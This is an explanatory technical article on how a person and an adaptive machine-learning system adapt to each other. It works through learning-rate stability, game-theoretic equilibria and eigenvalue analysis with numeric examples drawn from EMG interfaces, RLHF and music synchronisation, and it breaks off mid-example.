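# Convergence and instability when a human and a learned model adapt to each other

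## Two learners in one loop

Co-adaptation is the process by which a person and a machine-learning system adjust to each other while they interact. People get better at using a device with practice, and many devices now change with use too, because their software refits itself to the data the user produces. Each side then has to learn about something that keeps changing, partly in response to its own last adjustment. Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, call this the two-learner problem. Two parties that each update in response to the other are coupled learners. They may settle into a working arrangement, oscillate, or go further off course with every adjustment. Much depends on how large a correction each makes at a time.

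### A cursor and a chatbot

A contracting muscle produces a small electrical signal that electrodes on the skin can detect. In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), 14 people each wore a sheet of 64 electrodes around one forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a moving target. A decoder, an algorithm that turns muscle or brain signals into commands for a device, multiplied the 64 signals by a table of weights to get the cursor's speed in each direction. The weights started at random values, and participants were told beforehand that they might have no control at first. About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which weights best fitted the latest data and moved the decoder either 25% or 75% of the way towards them, depending on the trial. Meanwhile, participants were learning how their contractions moved the cursor,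 even as each update changed the effect of those contractions.

Neither the human nor the model does well as the only learner, although letting just one side learn would be simpler. Learning to use a fixed decoder can take people hours or days of practice, according to Madduri and colleagues. They also cite a trial of a brain-signal interface in which 22% of 168 beginners never gained efficient control even though the decoder adapted to them, possibly because they could not produce signals it could use. Engineers have mostly used rules of thumb to tune systems in which both sides learn. Amy Orsborn, a senior author of a 2026 paper on the muscle cursor, told Gillam (2026), in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that the design of co-adapting interfaces "was always ad hoc" before this work.

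Chatbots go through a slower version of the same loop. Their developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use those judgements to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. They adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This changes how the chatbot writes, so the reward model now has to score answers unlike any it was trained on. Developers usually respond by repeating the process. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes how each round works. The latest chatbot writes two new answers to each prompt, a judge picks one, and the developers retrain the reward model on the new choices, with or without the old ones, before optimising the chatbot against it. In the paper's experiments, a larger model with fixed preferences stood in for human judges, so only the chatbot and reward model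 learned. Real judges may come to expect different things of a chatbot as they read more of its answers, in which case the people are adapting too.

A round of this kind can take months, but some companies are much faster. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its text-completion model to users several times a day and trains on which suggestions they accept or reject. For its larger coding model, Cursor reports that feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose reward combines a preference model with models that predict user behavior. The people who supply such data are users rather than hired judges, and they are learning to use the product while its developers retrain it on what they do.

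Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry rule to turn people's choices into scores. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y), and the rule sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ at 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Developers fit the model by adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In practice, the software minimises a cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winner. The slope of this loss with respect to the score gap equals, in size, the probability the model gave to the loser. A comparison therefore barely moves the scores if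 the model gave the winner 95%, and pushes them 18 times as strongly if it gave the winner 10%.

### Costs, updates and fixed points

A cost is a number that measures how badly things are going for one party; lower is better. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, built about the simplest possible example. Participants moved a hand to make a bar on a screen as short as they could. The bar's height was the participant's cost, which depended on the hand's position h and on a number m that a machine chose out of sight. The machine had its own cost, ½m² − hm + h². For any given h, this cost is lowest when m = h. That is the machine's best response, the action that is best for one party given what the other is doing.

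In one of their experiments the machine approached its best response by gradient descent, which means stepping downhill on the cost. The slope of the cost as m changes is m − h, and the machine subtracts some multiple of it, so the new m is m − b(m − h). The multiplier b is the learning rate, which sets how large a correction a party makes at each update. A rate of 0.1 closes a tenth of the gap to the best response and a rate of 1 closes all of it. When both parties learn this way, with rate a for the person and b for the machine, the updates are:

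new h = h − a × (slope of the person's cost as h changes)

new m = m − b × (slope of the machine's cost as m changes)

Each line treats the other party as fixed, although both are adapting. The line for the person is also a modelling assumption. Madduri, who uses the same kind of update, calls it debatable whether a nervous system can compute the slope of its own cost, and Chasnov and colleagues report a result that could not have occurred if their participants had simply followed the rule.

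A fixed point is a pair of behaviours that neither party's update rule changes. With gradient updates, both gradients are zero there. The pair converges if repeated updates bring it ever closer to a fixed point, and the point is stable if the pair returns to it after a small disturbance. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable fixed point.

### One error, two correctors

Suppose a cursor is 10 millimetres to the right of its target. The person corrects a fraction a of the error e, and at the same moment the machine corrects a fraction b of it. The next error is e − ae − be, or (1 − a − b)e, and every further round multiplies it by the same factor. Both parties are minimizing the same loss, half the squared error, and the corrections ae and be are gradient steps on that loss. Because they share this objective, any problem comes from the updating alone.

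The error shrinks to zero only if the factor that multiplies it at each step lies between −1 and 1. When only the person adapts, this factor is 1 − a, so the error converges to zero for any rate a between 0 and 2. The same limits apply to the machine's rate b when only the machine adapts. When both adapt, the sum a + b must lie between 0 and 2.

| Person's rate a | Machine's rate b | Factor | Error in mm, round by round | Outcome |
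|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10, 4, 1.6, 0.64 | Settles from one side |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | Swaps sides for ever |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | Diverges |
| 1.1 | none | −0.1 | 10, −1, 0.1, −0.01 | Settles |

When a = b = 1, each party corrects the whole error, so together they correct it twice and the cursor lands equally far off on the other side. When a = b = 1.1, either party alone would reduce the error to within a tenth of a millimetre after two rounds, but together they make it a fifth larger every round.

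The problem arises because the person and the machine act on the same information at the same time. If the machine waited for the person's correction and then responded to the remaining error, each round would multiply the error by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.01 when both rates are 1.1. Taking turns would also solve the problem in the corridor example.

*Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization* (Wing, Endo and colleagues, 2014) models musicians who each shift their next note by a fraction of the last timing gap between them. For two players, the fractions must again sum to between 0 and 2 for the timing to stay stable, and above 1 the gap tends to alternate in sign. The gap varies least when the sum is exactly 1, if each player's internal clock is slightly noisy. With N players who all correct equally, each fraction must be below 2/N, and the best value is 1/N, or 0.25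 in a quartet. Two professional quartets played a 48-note passage of Haydn 15 times each, and their average fractions were 0.185 and 0.227, a little below this best value. The model explained only 34% and 14% of the variance in the gaps, compared with 10% and 4% when the researchers shuffled the order of the notes, so players do correct in this way, but much of the variation has other sources.

*The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* (van der Steen and Keller, 2013) reviews experiments in which people tapped in time with a computer that shifted its beat towards theirs. People typically correct between 0.2 and 0.8 of the gap. Timing was steadiest when the computer corrected between 0.3 and 0.5 of it, and an overly adaptive computer was harder to follow. This roughly matches the shared-error rule, since a person and a computer that each correct 0.5 of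 the gap together correct all of it. If the person corrects 0.8, the computer's fraction must stay below 1.2 to keep the sum under 2.

### How the rates divide the work

When the pair settles, we can calculate each learner's share of the total correction. Let e₀ be the starting error and e₁, e₂, … the later ones. The person's corrections add up to a(e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …). Each error is (1 − a − b) times the one before, so the errors sum to e₀/(a + b). The person has therefore made a/(a + b) of the total correction, and the machine b/(a + b).

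A person who corrects 0.1 of the error each round beside a machine that corrects 0.4 does a fifth of the adjusting. Doubling both rates leaves that share unchanged but lets the pair finish in a single round. The sum of the rates therefore determines whether the pair settles and how quickly, while their ratio determines how the adjustment is divided. A party's adaptive burden is its share of the total adjustment and the effort and time that share takes. The formula captures only the share, and a millimetre of correction may take attention and tire a person but take the machine almost no effort. The formula also counts only net movement. At a = b = 0.9, each party supplies half the correction, but the cursor swings back and forth, and the two parties' movements add up to nine times the original error.

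An uneven division is not necessarily bad. In one of the two quartets that Wing and colleagues recorded, the first violinist corrected an average of 0.113 of each gap, while the other players corrected 0.208. Two players with those fractions would split the correction about 35 to 65. In the other quartet, the fractions were almost equal. Both quartets had won international prizes.

The limit on the sum of the two learning rates does not apply to every loop. Madduri models the muscle cursor, in its simplest form, with one number for how strongly the person contracts in response to the target and another for how far the decoder moves the cursor per unit of contraction. The cursor's position is the product of the two. Each party's cost is the squared miss plus a penalty on the square of its own number, which represents effort. With the target at 1 and the penalty weight at ½, a pair that starts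 near a fixed point converges if each learning rate is between 0 and 1, whatever the other rate is. (The limit is 1 rather than 2 because the slope of a square includes a factor of two.) At that penalty, a small change by either party leaves the slope of the other's cost unaltered, so close to the fixed point each learns as if it were alone. If the penalty shrinks towards zero, either party alone could still use a rate of almost 1, but the two rates together must stay below 1. How much two learners interfere with each other therefore depends on how strongly a change by one alters the slope of the other's cost, as well as on their learning rates.

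### Does it settle, where, and who moved?

These three questions apply to any coupled pair, and a good answer to one can make a bad answer to another easy to miss. In the shared-error example, every combination of positions that puts the cursor on the target is a fixed point, and the starting positions and the two rates determine which one the pair reaches. After a disturbance, the error returns to zero, but the person and the machine generally settle in a different combination. This does no harm, because both are adapting only to reduce the error. When their objectives differ, where they settle matters more. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden point out in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that a single learner that settles at a stable point is at least at a local optimum. Coupled learners have no such guarantee and can settle at a point that is optimal for neither, or cycle endlessly.

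It is hard to tell from the errors alone how much each learner adapted. Only a + b can be recovered from the sequence of errors, so a person at 0.1 with a machine at 0.4 produces the same sequence as a person at 0.4 with a machine at 0.1. An engineer who wrote the machine's update rule knows b and can subtract it, but a real user's behaviour is not a single number. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) examined the method behind the muscle-cursor results, which estimates the user's behaviour afresh in each short window of data. Waggoner proved that the method can produce identical estimates for a user who never changes and a user whose changes cancel out within every window. Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder, independent of anything the person does, and measuring how the person responds to them.

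## The outcomes that two adapting parties can reach

A person and a machine with different objectives can settle at any of several outcomes, depending largely on what each assumes about how the other will react. Game theorists have named the main ones, and Chasnov and colleagues chose the two costs in their bar-shortening game so that each of these outcomes would fall at a different point.

### The two-number game

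The machine's cost, ½m² − hm + h², has its lowest value, zero, when the person's hand position h and the machine's number m are both 0. The person's cost is:

½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

This also has a minimum of zero, but at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7. The two objectives differ but are not directly opposed, and neither party controls both numbers.

For a fixed m, the person's best response is the h at which the slope of the person's cost is zero. The slope is h − m/3 + 2/15, so the best response is h = m/3 − 2/15. The machine's best response, as before, is to copy the person's number.

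### Nash equilibrium: each responds to the other

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, h* for the person and m* for the machine, from which neither can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. Both best-response equations must hold at this point. Substituting the machine's equation, m = h, into the person's gives (2/3)h = −2/15, so h* and m* are both −0.2. The person's cost is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.020.

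Both parties would do better at (0, 0), where the person's cost is 0.096 and the machine's is zero, but they don't stay there because the person can briefly do better still. While m is 0, the person's best response is about −0.133, which lowers the person's cost to 0.087. The machine then copies the move, and the person's cost rises to 0.124. The person moves again, to −0.178, the machine follows, and the person's cost reaches 0.137. Each move lowers the cost of the party making it, but together the moves take the pair towards −0.2, where both are worse off than at (0, 0).

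### Stackelberg equilibrium: one anticipates the other

A person who knew that the machine would copy every move could avoid this slide. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party (the leader) takes into account how the other (the follower) will best respond, and chooses accordingly.

Suppose first that the person leads. It helps to work out the person's cost for any machine that follows a rule of the form m = Lh, where L is how far the machine moves when the person moves by one unit. Replacing m with Lh gives:

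(½ − L/3 + 7L²/30)h² − (22L/75 − 2/15)h + 0.096

For a machine that copies the person, L = 1 and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096. Its slope, 0.8h − 0.16, is zero at h = 0.2, so the pair settles at (0.2, 0.2). The person's cost falls to 0.080. The machine's cost is ½h² whenever m = h, so it is 0.020 at both h = −0.2 and h = 0.2.

If the machine leads, it replaces h in its own cost with the person's best response, m/3 − 2/15. Its cost becomes (5/18)m² + (2/45)m + 4/225, which is lowest at m = −0.08. The person responds with −0.16. The costs are about 0.108 for the person and 0.016 for the machine, both lower than at the Nash equilibrium, even though only the machine accounts for how the other will respond.

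The party that leads gives up an immediate gain. With the person at −0.16, the machine could cut its cost from 0.016 to 0.013 by setting m to −0.16 as well, but the person would then respond to the new m, and the pair would drift back to the Nash equilibrium. The person faces a similar temptation at (0.2, 0.2), where moving the hand to −0.067 would cut the person's cost from 0.080 to 0.044 if m stayed at 0.2.

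### Conjectural equilibrium: each has a correct model of the other

At a Stackelberg equilibrium, only the leader accounts for how the other party will react. When the person leads this game, the machine treats h as fixed, although a person facing a machine that copies them would lower h by 0.2 for each unit that something else raised m. A machine that detected this could change its rule, the person could learn the new rule, and so on.

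The process can end at a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. A conjecture here is one party's belief about how far the other will move in response to its own move. The conjectures are consistent when both are correct and each party has chosen its best action given its conjecture.

Let L be the machine's response to the person, as before, and let K be the person's response to the machine. Each party now adds up the direct effect of its own move and the effect of the other's reaction:

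- For the person, (h − m/3 + 2/15) + L(7m/15 − h/3 − 22/75) = 0.
- For the machine, (m − h) + K(2h − m) = 0.

Solving the person's equation for h shows that h changes by K = (5 − 7L)/(15 − 5L) for each unit of m. The machine's equation gives L = (1 − 2K)/(1 − K). Combining the two gives 2L² + L − 5 = 0, whose solutions are L ≈ 1.351 and L ≈ −1.851.

The machine can approach the first solution by repeatedly measuring the person's response and updating its rule. If L starts at 1, successive updates bring it to 1.167, 1.257 and 1.303, each roughly halving the remaining distance to the solution. The second solution is unstable because the same updates move the machine away from it.

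With L = 1.351, the person's cost is about 0.475h² − 0.263h + 0.096, which is lowest at h ≈ 0.276, where the machine's number is about 0.373. The person's cost is then about 0.060, lower than at the Nash equilibrium or either Stackelberg equilibrium, while the machine's cost has more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine does worse even though its model of the person is more accurate than when it copied the person's number. It has correctly learned that raising m makes the person lower h, so it responds more steeply, and the person takes advantage of the steeper response.

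Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, explains how this point and the Nash equilibrium can both be optimal in games with quadratic costs by treating the conjectures themselves as the parties' choices. If the machine keeps its response rule, a person with a mistaken belief about that rule will choose an action that is no better than if the belief were correct, and usually worse. The same holds for the machine's belief about the person. Consistent conjectures are therefore a Nash equilibrium among conjectures, though not among actions. Chasnov also shows that many inconsistent pairs of conjectures are equilibria in this sense.

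Players' conjectures about each other can create stable points that the original game lacks. *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) simulates two leaders that each use a neural network to predict the other. In one example, the pair settles at a stable point that is neither a Nash nor a Stackelberg equilibrium and exists only because of what the networks have learned.

### Reverse Stackelberg equilibrium: one commits to a rule

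A leader can also commit to a rule for responding to the follower's action rather than to a single action. The follower then picks its best action under that rule. If the leader has chosen the rule that leads to its own best outcome, the result is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

In this game the machine can reach its minimum cost of zero if the person chooses h = 0. It therefore needs a rule under which h = 0 gives the person's lowest cost. Under m = Lh, this happens when the linear term in h vanishes from the person's cost, which requires 22L/75 = 2/15, or L = 5/11. The person's cost is then about 0.397h² + 0.096, so any move away from zero makes the bar longer. A person who responds perfectly to what the bar shows chooses h = 0, the machine's rule gives m = 0, and the machine's cost is zero.

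The person could do the same to the machine in a different experiment. If the person committed to h = 0.1 + 1.2(m − 0.7), the machine's best choice would be m = 0.7, and the pair would reach the person's optimum. The person would need to see m to follow this rule, but these experiments hid it. The machine could see h throughout.

| Outcome | Actions (h, m) | Costs (person, machine) |
|---|---|---|
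| Nash equilibrium | (−0.2, −0.2) | (0.144, 0.020) |
| Stackelberg, machine leads | (−0.16, −0.08) | (0.108, 0.016) |
| Stackelberg, person leads | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.080, 0.020) |
| Consistent conjectures | (0.276, 0.373) | (0.060, 0.043) |
| Machine commits to a rule (machine's optimum) | (0, 0) | (0.096, 0) |
| Person commits to a rule (person's optimum) | (0.1, 0.7) | (0, 0.185) |

People who played this game came close to several of these points, depending on how the machine adapted.

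Whether the machine's control harms the person depends on what it is compared with. At the machine's optimum, the person's loss is 0.096, which is lower than at the Nash equilibrium but higher than it would be if the person were the leader. An engineer who chose the machine's rule only to benefit the machine could still truthfully report that it made the user better off than if the two parties had simply reacted to each other.

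### Outcomes that neither party intended

When people say that a user and a system have ended up somewhere "nobody wanted", they can mean three different things, each of which requires a different remedy.

**Both could do better.** Both parties have lower costs at the machine's optimum than at the Nash equilibrium, and most of the other outcomes can also be improved for both. At (0.05, 0.2) the costs are about 0.051 for the person and 0.013 for the machine, so both would be better off than at the Nash equilibrium, either Stackelberg equilibrium or the conjectural equilibrium. But they wouldn't stay there without an agreement. The machine would lower its number to 0.05, and the person would move to −0.067. Better optimisation by each party separately doesn't help, because each is already doing its best given what it assumes about the other. They need something that binds them to the better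 pair, such as a shared objective or a commitment.

**They share a goal but settle on the worse convention.** Imagine a person who types requests to an assistant, either in full sentences or in keywords. The assistant's developers can tune it to one style or the other. Both sides want to minimise the minutes each task takes:

| | Assistant tuned to sentences | Assistant tuned to keywords |
|---|---|---|
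| Person types sentences | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Person types keywords | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Matching on sentences is best for everyone, but matching on keywords is also a Nash equilibrium, because if either side switches away from keywords alone, tasks take four minutes instead of two.

Suppose a new user, out of habit from search engines, types sentences only 30% of the time and keywords otherwise. Tuning the assistant to sentences would give an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 minutes, and tuning it to keywords would give 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6, so the developers choose keywords. The user then finds that keywords always work better and stops typing sentences. Each adjustment saves time, but the pair settles at two minutes when one was possible. If the user had typed sentences more than 40% of the time at the start, the same reasoning would have led to the better convention.

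An ordinary product test could miss the mistake. If developers gave an assistant tuned to full sentences to some users who type keywords, those users would take four minutes per task until they changed their habits, so a short test would favour the existing version. A fair test has to change both the assistant and the users' habits, or last long enough for users to relearn.

The equilibrium selection problem is to determine which of several equilibria a group will reach. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats it as a major challenge for explaining how people and AI systems come to coordinate. The usual test case is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a less valuable hare alone. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations of this game with AI learners and with agents built on prospect theory,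 a model of how people weigh gains and losses. Most pairings settled on the stag. In the repeated version, however, the AI learners drifted towards choosing each animal half the time, which is also an equilibrium of that version. They had come to value the two actions equally, so neither learner had a reason to change.

Real people may try to steer a partner towards the better convention. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* describes an experiment in which people played a Stag Hunt on a board with simulated partners. They took longer to move when the partner was learning than when it followed a fixed strategy, and in games they lost, they took longer routes across the board. The researchers suggest that the players may have been trying to guide the learning partners towards stags. If so, some people try to influence what a partner learns,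 a possibility that the definition of a Nash equilibrium leaves out.

**The outcome looks good only because preferences changed.** Suppose the keyword user comes to find sentences tedious, and after a year would choose keywords even if both took one minute. A satisfaction survey would show that the pair had reached the user's favourite arrangement, though the user would have rejected it at the start. Measurements taken only at the end can't reveal this change, because they depend on the user's new preferences. Detecting it requires a record of what the user preferred beforehand. Evaluating the outcome also requires a judgement about which preferences should count, since some changes of taste are just a person learning to enjoy something.

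### Is Nash the right prediction for people?

People make mistakes, get tired and rarely know the formula for what they are trying to minimize. An equilibrium might still describe where they end up, since a person can reach one by trial and error without calculating it.

The evidence from movement tasks is fairly encouraging. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned two classic games into tasks in which players tried to minimise physical effort. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of people mostly reached the Nash outcome, which in this game is mutual defection. People who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. This suggests that pairs defected because each person controlled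 only one role, not because the cooperative movement was too hard to find.

Evidence from a robot that assists wrist movements is weaker. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 participants alternated between two-minute trials with the robot's help and one-minute trials without it. The robot continually estimated each person's cost function from their movements. For a representative participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds on each assisted trial. This is consistent with the pair reaching an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the person was optimising, because almost any steady behaviour will match some cost function.

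The prediction also depends on what people believe about their partner. In a "beauty contest" game, each player names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone else averages 50, the best answer is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is about 22, and repeating the argument leads to zero, the Nash equilibrium. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same people played for money against other people and against large language models. They chose lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero. The change came mainly from players with strong strategic reasoning, and those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Since the same people played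 differently depending on the opponent, a single measure of human rationality wouldn't predict their choices.

The outcome also depends on the players' skill and the difficulty of the game. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025) found that people's ability to choose a best response and to reason about what others will do depends heavily on the game's complexity. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition* found that people who form more sophisticated beliefs about their opponents deviate less from game-theoretic predictions, especially in roles with more influence over the opponent.

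In a logit quantal response equilibrium, a common alternative to Nash equilibrium, players make errors but choose better actions more often than worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff), where β measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At β = 0 players choose at random, and as β grows they approach exact best responses. Each player's errors affect what is best for the other, so the equilibrium has to account for both players' errors.

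In the two-number game, errors of this kind barely change the prediction. The person's cost rises equally on either side of the best response, so their choices spread evenly around it, with a variance of 1/β, and the average choice at equilibrium stays at −0.2. If the machine holds its number at −0.2 and the person's choices have a standard deviation of 0.1, the person's average cost rises only from 0.144 to 0.149. In the beauty contest, however, nobody can choose a number below zero, so every error pushes the average up, and a player who expects errors should also choose a number above zero.

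Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, tried to improve on the logit model by also letting the two players' choices depend on each other. They compared both models with published data on people playing 12 games, each with two players and two actions. Their measure of misfit, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies match exactly, averaged 0.0040 for their model and 0.0093 for the logit model. But their model has four adjustable numbers per game, enough to fit almost any pattern in the four possible outcomes, whereas the logit model has one. Their version with only one adjustable number allows a fairer comparison and showed a smaller improvement, with a misfit of 0.0072. The logit model did better on their human–AI data, but no person played against an AI in those data. The researchers had combined the separate choices of people and language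 models as if they were independent, as the logit model also assumes.

Random errors may matter less than a mistaken description of what the person is trying to minimise. Suppose moving the hand away from the centre takes effort, adding h²/6 to the person's cost. The best response becomes h = m/4 − 1/10, and the Nash equilibrium moves from −0.2 to −0.133. An engineer who left out the effort would see a steady gap between predicted and actual behaviour and might mistake it for irrationality.

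The person's understanding of the machine can also change during the interaction. Nikolaidis, Nath, Procaccia and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, model people who begin with a wrong idea of what a robot can do and adapt to the robot only partially. The person makes the best choice given their current expectations, which change as the robot acts. An equilibrium calculated from the person's first impressions could therefore be wrong by the end of the session, and the robot may do better by first showing what it can do.

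Finally, good reasoning can lead a person away from the Nash equilibrium. Against a machine that copies every move, the person's best choice is 0.2, and the Nash choice of −0.2 results in a cost 80% higher.

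## Why two learners can circle, diverge or settle in the wrong place

Two learners can stay at an equilibrium once they reach it, but their updates may never take them there. Some equilibria are unstable, and learners can also be drawn to points that are not equilibria. Engineers have a standard test to distinguish these cases, based on how each learner's slope changes near a fixed point.

### Testing a fixed point

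The test concerns small deviations, so from here on h and m measure distances from the fixed point rather than the actions themselves. Close to the fixed point, each party's slope is roughly a weighted sum of the two deviations:

slope of the person's cost = ph + qm

slope of the machine's cost = rh + sm

Mathematicians call this step linearising, because it replaces curves with straight lines. The weights p and s are the curvatures of each party's cost in its own action. With the machine's action held fixed, the person's cost is at a local minimum if p is positive and at a local maximum if p is negative. The weight q is the change in the person's slope when the machine moves by one unit, and r is the change in the machine's slope when the person moves by one unit. The four weights form a two-by-two matrix that game theorists call the game Jacobian.

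At the Nash equilibrium of the bar-shortening game, p = 1, q = −1/3, r = −1 and s = 1. Suppose h is off by 1 and m by 1.73. The slopes are then 0.42 and 0.73, each 0.42 times the matching deviation. If both parties learn at a rate of 0.1, both deviations shrink by 4.2% a round and stay in the same ratio. If m is off by −1.73 instead, the multiple is 1.58 and the deviations shrink by 15.8% a round. These two multiples are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Every other deviation is a mixture of the two patterns, so every small deviation shrinks to zero and the equilibrium is stable. If an eigenvalue were negative, one pattern would grow.

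The larger eigenvalue also limits the learning rate. If both parties use a rate above 2/1.58, or about 1.27, the second pattern overshoots by more each round, although either party learning alone could use any rate below 2.

Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, proved a bound on how long convergence takes at a cautious learning rate that they calculate from the matrix. For this game that rate is about 0.11, and the bound guarantees that the pair will cover 99% of the distance to equilibrium within 246 rounds, although the slower pattern needs only about 95.

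### When the pair circles

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options while a machine predicts the choice. Let h be how far the person leans towards the first option, and m how strongly the machine bets on it. The person's loss is hm and the machine's is −hm, so the game is zero-sum. The only equilibrium is h = m = 0, where the person favours neither option and the machine bets on neither.

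The person's slope is m and the machine's is −h, so if both learn at a rate of 0.1, each round changes the person's lean, h, by −0.1m and the machine's bet, m, by +0.1h. Starting from h = 1 and m = 0, the machine raises its bet, the person starts to lean the other way, and the machine then reverses its bet. After 16 rounds the lean has almost vanished, but the bet has reached 1.08. After 63 rounds the pair has completed a full cycle, and the lean has grown from 1 to 1.37.

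The squared distance from equilibrium after one round is (h − 0.1m)² + (m + 0.1h)², which equals 1.01(h² + m²). The distance therefore grows by about 0.5% a round and doubles in about 139 rounds. It grows because each step is at right angles to the line back to the equilibrium, so the step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it.

In this game no combination of h and m keeps its proportions from one round to the next, so the eigenvalues can't be real numbers. They can be complex, because multiplying by a complex number can rotate a combination as well as stretch it. The real part of a complex eigenvalue measures how strongly the updates pull the pair towards the fixed point, and the imaginary part measures how fast the pair circles it. Here the eigenvalues are i and −i, whose real part is zero, so the updates don't pull the pair towards the fixed point. In general, a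 fixed point is stable at small enough learning rates if every eigenvalue has a positive real part, and unstable if any has a negative one.

Slower learning delays the problem but doesn't solve it. At a learning rate of 0.01, the distance still doubles about every 13,900 rounds. Taking turns stops the growth, but the pair keeps circling at roughly the same distance. Having one player learn faster than the other doesn't stop the circling either. Chasnov and colleagues simulated matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Different learning rates stretched the loops along the faster player's axis, but the real part of the eigenvalues stayed at zero.

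Adding a cost for effort helps. Suppose each party's cost also includes 0.05 times the square of its own action, which gives both costs a curvature of 0.1. The eigenvalues become 0.1 + i and 0.1 − i. At a rate of 0.1 the pair then spirals inwards by about 0.5% a round, but at a rate of 0.3 it still spirals outwards. The limit is about 0.2, whereas a single learner with the same curvature could use any rate up to 20. Circling can therefore make a rate unsafe even when it would be very cautious for either party alone.

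An outward spiral can eventually stay within bounds. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) notes that gradient learning in a two-player game can reproduce the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a steady cycle. With three players, it can reproduce the Lorenz system, which is chaotic. Cycles can also arise without opposed interests, since late feedback or circular preferences can make cooperating learners oscillate.

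### Does relative speed matter?

An engineer usually controls how fast the machine learns but not how fast the person does, so it would be useful to know whether a stable equilibrium stays stable when one learner speeds up.

If each party controls a single number and both take small steps, a strict Nash equilibrium that is stable at equal learning rates is stable at any rates. Suppose the person learns at rate a and the machine at rate b. The rates multiply the two rows of the matrix, so the eigenvalues now add up to ap + bs, and their product is ab(ps − qr). Both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when this sum and this product are positive. At a strict Nash equilibrium, where either party would do worse by changing its number alone, p and s are positive, so the sum is positive at any rates. The sign of the product depends only on ps − qr, so the rates can't change it. Chasnov,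 Calderone and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, along with a partial converse: if a stable point is not a Nash equilibrium, some ratio of learning rates makes it unstable.

The term −qr also explains why the parties' interests affect stability. In a zero-sum game q = −r, so −qr is never negative and interaction can only help stability. If the parties share an objective, q = r and interaction works against stability. Suppose both minimize ½h² + ½m² + 2hm. Neither can lower this by moving alone from zero, so zero is a Nash equilibrium, but they can lower it by moving in opposite directions. One eigenvalue is −1, so the pair moves away from zero.

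| Interests | Is every strict Nash equilibrium stable? | Is every stable point a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Directly opposed | Yes | No |
| Shared | No | Yes |
| Mixed | No | No |

Leaving an unstable equilibrium helps two learners with shared interests, because they move towards something better for both, but learners with mixed interests may miss the only equilibrium there is. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that gradient learners who start at random have zero probability of converging to an unstable Nash equilibrium. They also tested how common these equilibria are in games where two players steer the same moving system, each applying a correction proportional to the system's current state. They drew 1,000 random systems for each setting of the costs. In the worst setting, about a quarter had a Nash equilibrium that gradient learners would avoid. Shared control of a wheelchair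 or a robot arm has a similar structure, but the systems were random, so the figure isn't an estimate for real devices.

In most interfaces, each party also controls more than one number. In a second paper with the same title, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) showed that Nash equilibria of zero-sum games remain stable at any ratio of learning rates, however many numbers each party controls. When the parties share interests, the equilibrium is stable at any ratio if each party's own curvature is large enough compared with the interaction. There is no such guarantee when their interests are mixed.

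A small example shows how this can happen. The person controls two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the machine controls m:

person's cost = ½h₁² + 2h₂² − h₁m + 4h₂m

machine's cost = ½m² + 2(h₁ + h₂)m

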